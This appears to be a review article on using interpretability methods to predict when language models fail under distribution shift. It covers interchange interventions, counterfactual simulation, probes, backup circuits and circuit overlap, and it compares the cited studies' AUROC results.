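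Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying *x*₁ from the source should make the answer "true". But copying *h*₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false". The value of *x*₁ lies along a direction that combines both activations, 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂. Copying the component along that direction gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is "true".

**Distributed alignment search** (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such directions automatically. Let *r* be the list of *d* activations at some layer and token, and let *Q* be a matrix with *k* rows, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. Together these directions span a subspace. The intervention is

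*r*_new = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*) *r*_base + *Q*ᵀ*Q* *r*_source.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *r* unchanged, and *Q*ᵀ*Q* keeps only the part of *r* inside the subspace. The new activations therefore match the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. DAS adjusts *Q* step by step to bring the language model's output after each swap as close as possible to the high-level causal model's prediction. The language model's weights don't change.

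**Interchange intervention accuracy** (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the output matches that prediction. If the output matches after 930 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 0.93. For the price task, Huang and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and found both checks at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price. The lower check was in layers 8 to 10, and the upper check was in layers 11 and 12.

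### Checking a new answer

The same swap can test a single new answer, a method that Huang and colleagues call **counterfactual simulation**. In the simplest case, the input *X* determines one variable *V*, which determines the output *Y*. If the model followed this mechanism perfectly, *V* would contain everything about the input that matters for the answer:

*P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*) = *P*(*Y* | *V* = *v*(*x*)).

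In practice, the output also depends on background features *B*, such as the wording or the currency sign. To estimate how strongly *V* determines the answer by itself, the researcher averages over the background:

*P*(*Y* | *V*) = Σ_*B* *P*(*Y* | *V*, *B*) *P*(*B* | *V*) = E_*B*[*P*(*Y* | *V*, *B*)].

The researcher takes the value of *V* from the new input and the background *B* from **verified inputs**, which are in-distribution inputs that the model is known to have answered correctly. Drawing the two separately makes them independent, so *P*(*B* | *V*) equals *P*(*B*). Each swap of the value into a verified input gives one estimate of *P*(*Y* | *V*, *B*), and the score is the average over many swaps.

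Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether an item at £9 costs between £2 and £6. Under the proposed mechanism, it can answer "yes" only if its checks against the lower and upper limits both come out true. The researcher takes ten verified questions in dollars where the price passes the lower check but fails the upper one, and copies the result of the upper check from the £9 question into each. If that result was "true", nearly all ten answers should change to "yes". If only three do, the score is 0.3, which suggests that the model's "yes" did not come from the mechanism. For a correct "yes" about an item at £5, perhaps nine would change. The researcher tests the lower check the same way, using verified questions that fail it.

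The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer to the new question, because they can work out what the variable should be from the model's own answer. The method can therefore miss a consistent mistake. If the model misread £9 as £5, the upper check would come out clearly true, the verified answers would change to "yes", and the wrong answer would get a high score. Huang and colleagues also noted that the model might skip the upper check and answer "no" whenever the lower check fails. In those cases, the swaps can't show what the upper check would have been.

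### What the alternatives cost

Counterfactual simulation is slow because the researcher has to rerun the model for every verified input. **Value probing** avoids these reruns by reading the variable's value from the subspace that DAS found, without intervening on that subspace. Huang and colleagues train a classifier on verified inputs to predict the value, such as whether the upper check is true. The score for a new input is the classifier's probability for the most likely value. A probability near 50% suggests that the model did not compute the variable clearly.

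An ordinary **correctness probe** learns directly from examples of right and wrong answers, usually from the activations at the last token of the prompt. It does not require any theory of how the model solves the task. Confidence scores, based on the probabilities of the output tokens, don't require training either. The costs below are for an answer of *N* tokens and *K* verified inputs:

| Method | Needs wrong answers for training | Needs a known mechanism | Runs of the model per prediction |
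|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | No | No | *N* |
| Correctness probe | Yes | No | 0.5 to *N* |
| Counterfactual simulation | No | Yes | *N* × *K* |
| Value probe | No | Yes | About 0.5*N* |

A probe can require only part of a model run, because the run can stop at a middle layer. Methods that don't need examples of wrong answers are convenient when a model rarely makes mistakes.

### Results on ten shifts

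Huang and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks. Besides judging price ranges, Llama had to pick out the name that appears only once in a sentence, give the country of a city, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter when asked which book a passage came from. They changed each task in two ways that should not affect how to solve it. Because they don't know exactly what Llama's training data contain, they use "out-of-distribution" to mean different from the verified inputs.

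Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC on 8 of the 10 shifts, and it improved the average by 13.84% over earlier baselines. These are some of the results, taking the best of four versions of confidence in each case:

| Task and change | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
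| Price range: another currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Unrepeated name: names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Country of a city: both example cities in Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Exam questions: a distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

On price questions with the usual dollar sign, the correctness probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. Changing the currency sign lowered the probe's score by about 0.33 and counterfactual simulation's by only 0.05. The probe had probably learned cues to errors specific to the original prompts.

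Confidence did best on the longer Harry Potter passages, but only when the researchers measured it on the tokens that contained the answer. That version of the measure scored 0.49, no better than guessing, when they rephrased the question instead. Someone who had to choose a version in advance would do worse than the table suggests.

The city task shows the effect of the size of the shift most clearly. The prompt gives two example cities with their country, then asks about a city in another country. When both examples were in Vietnam, Llama was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of confidence fell to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. One likely mistake is to repeat "Suriname" from the examples. The activations at the new city's name would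 then encode a different country, which a swap could reveal.

Counterfactual simulation helped little on the exam questions, and on the original format it did slightly worse than confidence (0.79 against 0.81). The questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism they are known to share is the multiple-choice format. Huang and colleagues could check only the position of the option the model chose. This can reveal an error in reporting the choice, but not a mistake in the algebra that led to it.

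The balanced test sets make the predictions look more useful than they would be in practice, where wrong answers are rarer. Suppose a cutoff flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. On a balanced test set, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. But Llama was right on 91% of the price questions with the new currency sign. Out of 1,000 such questions, the same cutoff would flag 72 wrong answers and 182 right ones, so only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong. That could still be good enough for choosing which answers to double-check.

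### Does a successful swap mean a good predictor?

In the original test conditions, variables with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early-layer representations controlled the output almost perfectly but still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. Geiger and colleagues had found a related problem. In one of their experiments, swapping a subspace changed the output exactly as if the subspace held the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". The subspace actually held the identities of the two words, from which the network could compute the relation later.

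In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) independently tested both methods. They asked two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to write programs and then judge whether each program was correct, and they tried to predict when that judgment was right. Their proposed mechanism had a single variable, an internal "yes" or "no" verdict on the program.

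For Qwen3-Coder, the results partly agree with those of Huang and colleagues. When the programming language changed, value probing and counterfactual simulation both averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. Intervening on the subspace therefore worked no better than just reading it, which takes less compute. Probes on random subspaces of the same size scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the choice of directions mattered.

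For gpt-oss, neither method was significantly better than the best alternative. In some of its layers, more than 90% of swaps succeeded, but value probes there predicted errors no better than probes on random subspaces. Errors were even harder to predict when the programming problems changed from algorithmic puzzles to practical tasks. After that change, both methods scored below 0.5 for Qwen3-Coder, while confidence scored 0.55.

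The methods are even worse at picking out individual mistakes than the 0.73 suggests. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the AUROC fell to about 0.62. Most of the methods' advantage came from recognizing problems on which the model's judgment was unreliable.

### Building an input that breaks the mechanism

Knowing a mechanism can also help researchers predict what kind of input will cause mistakes before they have seen any mistakes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens of varying lengths, without an image of the page, so it has to keep count of characters.

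Researchers found that a language model estimates how many characters the current line contains, compares this with the width of earlier lines, and starts a new line if the next word won't fit. To check this, they replaced the model's activations within a six-dimensional subspace with the average activations for other character counts, which changed where the model broke the line.

Some of the attention heads involved normally attend from one line break back to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues searched other kinds of text to see what else these heads do. In records of code changes, the heads sometimes attended to the marker "@@" instead, perhaps because a line count may need to start there. The researchers therefore expected "@@" to shift the heads' attention away from the previous line break in ordinary prose too.

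The researchers inserted "@@" into a passage where the next word, "aluminum", was too long for the line, and kept the line length the same. Before the insertion, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. The insertion disrupted that prediction, and the attention heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break. Inserting "@@" also worked when they asked the model which of two pieces of text was shorter.

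Inserting any odd characters might have disrupted the line-break prediction, so the researchers tested 180 different two-character strings. Most only moderately lowered the probability of a line break, which usually remained the model's top prediction. The few strings with a large effect came mostly from code, and strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

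Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure how often their understanding of the mechanism would predict mistakes in ordinary text, and it offers little help to a reader who only wants to know whether the next line break is right. But they could identify "@@" as a weak point without first collecting examples of failures. That would be hard to guess from the model's accuracy on prose or its confidence.

### When nobody knows the mechanism

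These methods require someone to already know how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues took their mechanisms from earlier research, and DAS can only look for variables that a person has proposed. It is disputed whether the evidence must be causal, since Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* that observation alone could predict behavior on the parentheses task.

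Predicting errors from a mechanism is also less useful when researchers know too much or too little. Anyone who fully understands the price task can calculate the right answer and doesn't need to predict whether the model will get it. For the exam questions, the known mechanism explains too little of how the model reaches its answers. The city task is a useful middle case because a researcher can locate where the model represents "the country of this city" without knowing which country is correct.

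A developer who has plenty of labeled mistakes can train a predictor of errors without understanding the mechanism. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes one called Gnosis, a network of about 5 million parameters that reads a language model's final-layer activations and attention patterns over a whole response. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate copy for each of several models, using the model's own right and wrong answers to math and trivia questions. Generating the data and training the predictor cost about $25 for the largest model, which has 20 billion parameters.

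On new math questions, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the model. It also worked on a new kind of question, though less well, scoring 0.74 to 0.83 on academic questions from a benchmark it had not trained on. In the math tests, it was nearly as accurate after seeing only 40% of a response as after seeing all of it, which is early enough to stop a failing attempt. These scores can't be compared directly with those for counterfactual simulation because the models and tasks were different.

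A predictor of a model's errors may score well mostly because it recognizes hard questions. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model's activations at the end of a programming problem, before the model had written any code. The probe predicted whether the code would be correct with an AUROC of 0.88, and prompt length explained only part of this. Campos and colleagues got a similar AUROC of 0.89 with Qwen3-Coder. But a probe that has seen only the problem cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one, and when they compared programs for the same problem, their probe's AUROC was 0.51, about chance.

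## Must an internal pattern cause a behavior in order to predict it?

Researchers disagree about whether predicting a model's behavior from an internal pattern requires evidence that the pattern affects the behavior. Li and colleagues used a model's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow, and their forecasts did not depend on whether the heads help carry out that rule. Huang and colleagues predicted errors from variables that they had already shown to affect the model's answers.

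### The case for requiring a cause

A pattern that a model doesn't use may correlate with correct answers only because of a quirk of the familiar data. There is no particular reason for that correlation to hold when the data change. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that only patterns the model uses can reliably predict its behavior.

They tested this by training the same kind of correctness probe on activations from different places in the model. These are the average AUROCs over their five tasks and ten shifts:

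| What the probe reads | Original inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal variables | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Background information | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Causal variables predicted better than background information on seven of the ten shifts. But they also predicted much better on the original inputs, so this comparison mainly shows that they contain more information about errors. The last token is a better comparison because it predicted almost as well as the causal variables on the original inputs but declined more after the shift. Most of that difference came from one task, picking out the name that appears only once.

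### Flattening the attention

To test whether the parentheses models rely on their attention patterns, Li and colleagues used **uniform attention ablation**. They made every head attend equally to all the positions available to it and left the rest of the model unchanged. The heads could still output an average of the information at those positions, but they could no longer give violations more weight than other symbols.

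The researchers flattened all the heads at once to treat every model the same way, since some models have several hierarchical heads and others have none. The result therefore doesn't show which head was responsible. When they flattened one head at a time, the effects were smaller but went in the same direction.

Violation-detecting and sign-matching heads both predict nesting. After ablation, models with violation-detecting heads nested less, but those with sign-matching heads nested more, so the sign-matching heads' attention had been working against the rule it predicted. Similarly, fire engines outside a house are good evidence of a fire, but sending them away would make the fire worse.

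However, this reversal depends on which strings the researchers used to classify the heads:

| Strings used to classify the heads | Nesting after ablation: violation-detecting | Nesting after ablation: sign-matching |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (ID) | Tends to fall | Tends to fall |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Falls | Rises |

A forecaster can classify heads only on in-distribution (ID) strings, and ablating heads classified this way tended to reduce nesting whatever their type. One likely reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings switched to favoring violations on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings. The reversal therefore shows only that attention can correlate with a rule and still work against it, and the heads behind the actual forecasts mostly belonged to models whose attention helped.

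The models that turn statements into questions provide a more direct test, because the researchers identified their heads on ID sentences. In the 59 models that had the predictive head, flattening its attention pattern lowered average OOD accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and replacing the pattern with an average one raised it by 0.2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, and all 59 models kept perfect ID accuracy. The head therefore predicted the rule, but there was no sign that the model relied on it. Li and colleagues call the reversal in the parentheses models an existence proof, not a general result.

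### Why a model might work against its own rule

Li and colleagues suggest two explanations for the sign-matching heads. The heads may be **spandrels**, side effects of learning the nesting rule with no function of their own. Or they may do something useful on ID strings and malfunction on OOD ones.

The second explanation is plausible because a sign-matching head points to the violations on ID strings with too many closing parentheses, but normally points away from them on OOD strings. If later parts of the model treat the head's output as evidence of violations, they would miss the violations in OOD strings. The researchers have not tested this.

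They reject a third possibility, that the heads are leftovers from an earlier stage of training. Weight decay tends to remove parts that a model no longer needs, but sign-matching heads were more common in models trained with it. The first-symbol heuristic looks much more like a leftover. It survived only without weight decay, and many one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have used it earlier in training.

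### Backup circuits

Flattening all the attention reduced ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average but often changed OOD accuracy a lot. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). A researcher who ran the ablation only on ID data could easily have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues suspect that the models contain **backup circuits**, which make up for the loss on familiar data but are unreliable on unfamiliar data. There may be a simpler explanation. Counting is enough to classify every ID string, and a head can compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses while attending equally to all of them.

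Backups exist in other models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help it write "Mary". The model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than its score for "John", and ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), such compensation occurs across model sizes and families but is usually incomplete.

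Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component when researchers examine each component separately in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once after removing them. Ablating a backup has a much larger effect the second time. Ranking heads by this increase identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

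Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true, and found that one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect. They then varied the strength λ of the signal from these neurons, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. For most of the other components they examined, the contribution *E* to the right answer followed a straight line:

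*E*(λ) = *own* + *γ*λ.

Suppose *own* is 0.5 and *γ* is −2. The component contributes −1.5 in the intact model, which works against the right answer, and 0.5 when the main signal is removed. It responds to the signal in the same way in both cases, even though it seems to be compensating for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative *γ* a **counterweight**. Of the 81 components they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main signal. They chose components connected with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

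Larger language models also contain counterweights, parts that oppose the answer the model gives, so sign-matching heads are not just a quirk of tiny models trained on parentheses. Ahmad and colleagues did not study whether such parts could help predict behavior on unfamiliar data.

### Realism, instrumentalism and biomarkers

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about theories. Realists hold that the things in a good theory, such as quarks, really exist. Instrumentalists hold that a theory's purpose is to predict what we observe, whether or not its parts correspond to anything real. A realist would want to know whether a model really has a nesting procedure and what the heads do in it. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side and consider it justified to describe a model as hierarchical if that description predicts how the model treats new strings.

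Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, defend a similar approach by comparing it to medicine. A **biomarker** is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that indicates a person's health or risk of disease. Researchers linked cholesterol to heart disease well before they understood how the body processes fats. Chou and colleagues want similar markers for neural networks, which could be measured on familiar data and used to predict failures before anyone understands the mechanism.

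The analogy supports using a correlation to identify who is at risk, but not to choose a treatment, since changing a marker may do nothing for the disease. A doctor needs a trial to find out whether a treatment works, and a trial can show that it does without explaining how. Similarly, a forecaster might have causal evidence without fully understanding the mechanism.

Interventions can mislead too. Li and colleagues point out that gene editing can itself activate a tumor-suppressing gene. The cells that survive tend to be those with a defective response, which can distort the results of cancer research. Ablation may likewise disturb more of a network than the part a researcher meant to test.

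### When the population of models changes

The standard objection to relying on a correlation is that it may hold only for the models where someone found it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that we can't say when a method will stop working unless we know why it works. They accept that probes and similar tools can be useful, but point out that many have failed after a distribution shift.

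The parentheses experiments include an example of such a failure. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the OOD strings, so all leaned toward nesting. A standard LSTM has no attention heads, so anyone who took the absence of a hierarchical head as a sign of counting would be wrong about every one. Flattening the Transformers' attention also changes the population. None of the flattened models has a hierarchical head anymore, yet some nest more than before.

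The held-out tests partly answer the objection, since hierarchical heads still helped to predict nesting in models trained with unseen settings. But these models were also small Transformers trained on the same strings, and the researchers had presumably chosen their definition of a hierarchical head after studying this population of models. The tests don't show whether such heads would still predict nesting under a new architecture, different training data or a training method that encourages the heads directly.

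Causal knowledge doesn't guarantee better forecasts either, at least in the related problem of choosing input features. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 tasks in areas such as health and employment. Models that used all available features were always more accurate than those restricted to causes of the outcome, in both familiar and new domains. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the relationship between several of these causes and the outcome changed between domains, while some non-causal features remained stable. The assumptions behind causal prediction therefore did not hold in those data.

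*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with skin cancer. Suppose a model has to predict the disease in a new group of patients. Relying only on the causes of the disease is the safer choice if the symptoms may look different in that group. But if one symptom looks the same, a model that ignores it loses useful information. Kostin and colleagues find that causal knowledge helps most when the new data differ greatly from the training data. For neural networks, this suggests that an internal pattern that only correlates with a behavior may be good enough to predict it in a model trained from a new random seed, but much riskier to use for a new kind of model.

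### Which evidence suits which forecast

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, or what tends to go with what. The middle rung is intervention, or what happens if we change something. The highest is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung can't by itself support a claim on a higher one.

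"Models with this head usually nest" is a claim about association, so data from many models are the right evidence for it. The same is true of predicting which of several models will be more accurate. In both cases, the forecaster has to check that the new models resemble those in which the correlation was found. An ablation is not strictly necessary, though it may help show which changes would break the correlation.

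"This model would nest less without the head" is a claim about the effect of an intervention, and the sign-matching heads show how wrong such a claim can be when it is based on correlation. Steering, which means adding something to a model's activations to change its behavior, raises the same problem. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the directions best suited to probing steer only weakly. The difference between the average activations for two kinds of example steers much better, and its cosine similarity with the probing directions was 0.25 to 0.46, where 1 would mean the same direction.

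Causal evidence has helped most in predicting which answers will be wrong. The forecaster has only one model, with no others to compare it with, and a probe trained on the model's mistakes on familiar data may have learned cues that disappear after a shift. Testing whether a variable affects the answer eliminates some of these cues but not all, because a variable can control a model's answers and still predict its errors poorly. The forecaster therefore also has to test the predictions themselves, preferably on more than one kind of shift.

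## Do language models generalize when they reuse the same circuit?

Predicting a model's errors from its mechanism requires working out the mechanism first. It is easier to check whether a model uses the same circuit for different versions of a task, because this doesn't require knowing what the circuit does. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun argues that a strong model should apply the same method to inputs of any length. A model that learns a separate method for each length can store only a limited number of them, so it must fail beyond some length.

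Using one method everywhere doesn't guarantee right answers, though. A model that compares numbers by counting digits treats whole numbers and decimals alike, so it wrongly picks 0.65 as larger than 0.8. A model with two circuits can also do well if both work. Reuse may make generalization more likely, but researchers have to measure by how much.

### Measuring circuit stability

Researchers usually treat each connection in a model as either inside a circuit or outside it. Sun uses a **soft circuit** instead, which gives every connection a score for how much harm its ablation does. For a connection *e*, the score is

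*c*(*e*) = E[*L*(*M*₋ₑ(*x*), *y*) − *L*(*M*(*x*), *y*)].

Here *M* is the model, *M*₋ₑ is the model without that connection, and *L* measures the error on input *x* when the right answer is *y*. Sun estimates the scores with a version of attribution patching that averages the slope at several points along the swap, which is more accurate than using the slope at one point.

Sun then divides the task into subtasks, such as sums of different lengths, and compares their soft circuits in pairs by rank correlation, which is high when the same connections matter most in both. **Circuit stability** is the average of these correlations, with more weight given to common subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, Sun uses the division with the lowest average.

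The definition applies to any network with identifiable connections, and other researchers have developed related circuit measures for image classifiers.

### Adding numbers of different lengths

Sun tested gemma-2-2b, a language model from Google with 2 billion parameters and more than 79,000 connections, on adding two numbers. Each number had one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths, and Sun treated each combination as a subtask. Linking subtasks whose soft circuits had a rank correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families:

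- Both numbers have the same length, as in 345 + 678.
- The lengths differ by one digit, as in 345 + 67.
- The second number has a single digit, as in 34,567 + 8.
- The first number is longer, as in 34,567 + 12.
- The second number is longer, as in 12 + 34,567.

The number of families depends on the cutoff. At 0.4 there is only one family, which suggests that some components matter for all addition. Near 1, every subtask is its own family. But the five groups also appeared on a map of the soft circuits made without a cutoff.

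Gemma used different circuits for pairs such as 34,567 + 12 and 12 + 34,567, although a model that had learned that order doesn't affect a sum could handle both in the same way. When Sun tested Gemma on 1,000 problems per subtask, it tended to do better with the longer number first, and in some cases swapping the lengths changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy also dropped steeply between some neighboring subtasks in different families, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one.

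Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer. For two of the families, an exponential curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation, though such a close fit is less impressive for a curve with three adjustable parameters and only eight subtasks per family.

The study shows that changes in circuit accompany changes in accuracy in one model, but it does not use circuits to predict accuracy. Sun measured both on the same subtasks and needed the right answers to calculate the soft circuits, so accuracy could already be measured directly. A stricter test would use circuits from short sums to predict accuracy on long ones.

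### Parentheses and written reasoning

Sun also tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on expressions that are either true or false. If the only operator in an expression is "not", as in "not not True", adding parentheses never changes its value. Phi-1.5 still used significantly different circuits with and without parentheses, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%.

Once an expression also contains "and", parentheses can matter. For example, "(not False) and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits differed here too, but accuracy was much more stable. Sun therefore says that greater circuit stability isn't always better, and that the level of stability should match what we know about the task. This is reasonable, but it limits the method, because a difference between circuits was a bad sign in one case and a good sign in the other, and only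 someone who already knew the rules of logic could tell which.

A third study tested **chain-of-thought** prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b judged whether sports statements were plausible. For example, "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is implausible because Cazorla plays soccer. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy and circuit stability in both models.

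However, Sun divided these questions into five groups at random, so each group had a similar mix of questions. The result shows that the measured circuit varied less from one sample of questions to another, not that the models reused a circuit for different kinds of question.

### The same sums in numerals and words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, came closer to a real forecast. They gave 13 language models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits. The models did better on some of the four versions than on others, although a person who can read the words would find them about equally easy.

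To locate a circuit, the researchers gave a model a problem such as "44 + 22 =" and the same problem with its signs flipped, "44 − 22 =". They recorded its answer to each, right or wrong, and measured how strongly it preferred the first answer to the second. They rescaled this preference, *M*, to be 1 on the original problem *x* and 0 on the flipped problem *x*′. Attribution patching then gives each unit *i* a score:

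score_*i* = (*a*_*i*(*x*) − *a*_*i*(*x*′)) · ∂*M*/∂*a*_*i*.

Here *a*_*i* is the unit's activation at the end of the prompt, and the slope ∂*M*/∂*a*_*i* is computed on the flipped problem. If the activation is 0.7 on the original problem and 0.2 on the flipped one, and the slope is 0.1, the score is 0.05. Swapping in this unit's original activation alone should then move the model about 5% of the way toward its original preference. The circuit for a format is the 1% of units with the highest average scores.

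This procedure never uses the correct answers. It finds the units that produce the model's actual answers, which matters in a format where most of those answers are wrong.

The researchers compared circuits by **Jaccard overlap**, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of 100 units share 25, there are 175 different units in total, and the overlap is 25/175, or 0.14. Two random selections of 1% of the units would have an overlap of only about 0.005. These are the results for the 13 models:

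| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

On average, a model's circuit for English words shares about a quarter of its units with its circuit for numerals. Overlap and accuracy were both highest in English and lowest in Italian. The languages ranked in the same order by overlap in all 13 models, but the models probably all saw far more English than Italian in training, so this is weaker support than 13 independent results would be.

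The last column is about choosing between models. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeral circuit tended to be more accurate in English. With only 13 models, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 for English and from about −0.1 to 0.8 for Italian, so the two languages may not really differ. Model size might also explain the correlation, if larger models both share more units and make fewer mistakes. De Varda and colleagues don't report whether overlap predicts accuracy better than a model's size or its score on numerals.

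### Forecasting single answers

To predict whether a model would get a problem right, the researchers added up the scores that the units in its numeral circuit had while it solved that problem in words. They call this sum the problem's **loading** on the numeral circuit. The median correlation between loading and a right answer was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The correlation was positive and significant for 12, 11 and 9 of the 13 models, respectively.

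The answer was almost always wrong when the loading was low. A high loading made a right answer more likely but far from certain, since a model may use its adding circuit and fail for another reason, perhaps because it misread one of the number words. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success.

Part of this asymmetry comes from the models' low accuracy. In Italian, the median model gets 93% of the problems wrong, so always predicting "wrong" would be right 93% of the time. With any predictor, the outcome also becomes harder to guess as the chance of success rises from near zero toward 50%. Low loading is more informative in English, where right answers are more common.

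The researchers also checked that the numeral circuit affects the models' answers. They ran each model on a flipped problem in words and replaced the activations of the circuit's units with those from the original problem. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much larger than for random units. But because the swap restores the model's preference for its own answer, whether right or wrong, the result doesn't show that making the model use the circuit more would correct a mistake.

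The numeral circuit helps predict the models' answers mainly because the models are accurate on numeral problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found using numeral problems that the model got wrong was nearly useless for predicting its answers in words, although the researchers had only 400 such problems. When they sampled problems so that accuracy was 80% in every format, the circuit from any format helped predict answers in any other.

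A forecaster can get much of this information without opening the model. **Output entropy** measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. It is −Σ*p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each token, so it is zero when the model is certain. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with entropy, another confidence measure and two probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They then divided up the variation in correctness that the five predictors explained together:

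| Format | Share explained by circuit loading | Share explained by output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish words | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian words | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy did about as well as loading in English and clearly better in the other two languages, and it takes only one run of the model. Loading still added some predictive information in all three, so a forecaster could use both. Loading also matched or beat both probes, but the researchers had trained those on 2,000 numeral problems. A probe trained on right and wrong answers in words might have done better, but it would require collecting those labels.

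De Varda and colleagues suggest using the same method wherever a model is strong in one format and weak in another, though they have not tested this. For example, a circuit found using Python programs might help predict which programs a model will get wrong in a less common programming language.

### Does overlap mean that two circuits do the same job?

A model may use the same components for two tasks without using the same algorithm, because those components may do something useful for many tasks, such as keeping track of word order. Researchers have nonetheless often treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cites a study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for two different tasks had 78% of their attention heads in common.

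The size of an overlap also depends on how researchers measure it. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found similar circuits for arithmetic in numerals and in English words, which seems to conflict with the low overlaps that de Varda and colleagues reported. Four of their five models were also among the 13, so the models are unlikely to be the reason. Kisako and colleagues compared connections instead of units, kept a larger share of them, and used simpler problems such as 2 × 1 + 3. An overlap of 0.14 therefore means little unless it is compared with others measured the same way.

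The models used different circuits when they had to write "2 × 1 + 3" in words without calculating the answer. This supports the idea that circuits depend on the skill a task requires and not just on the symbols in the prompt.

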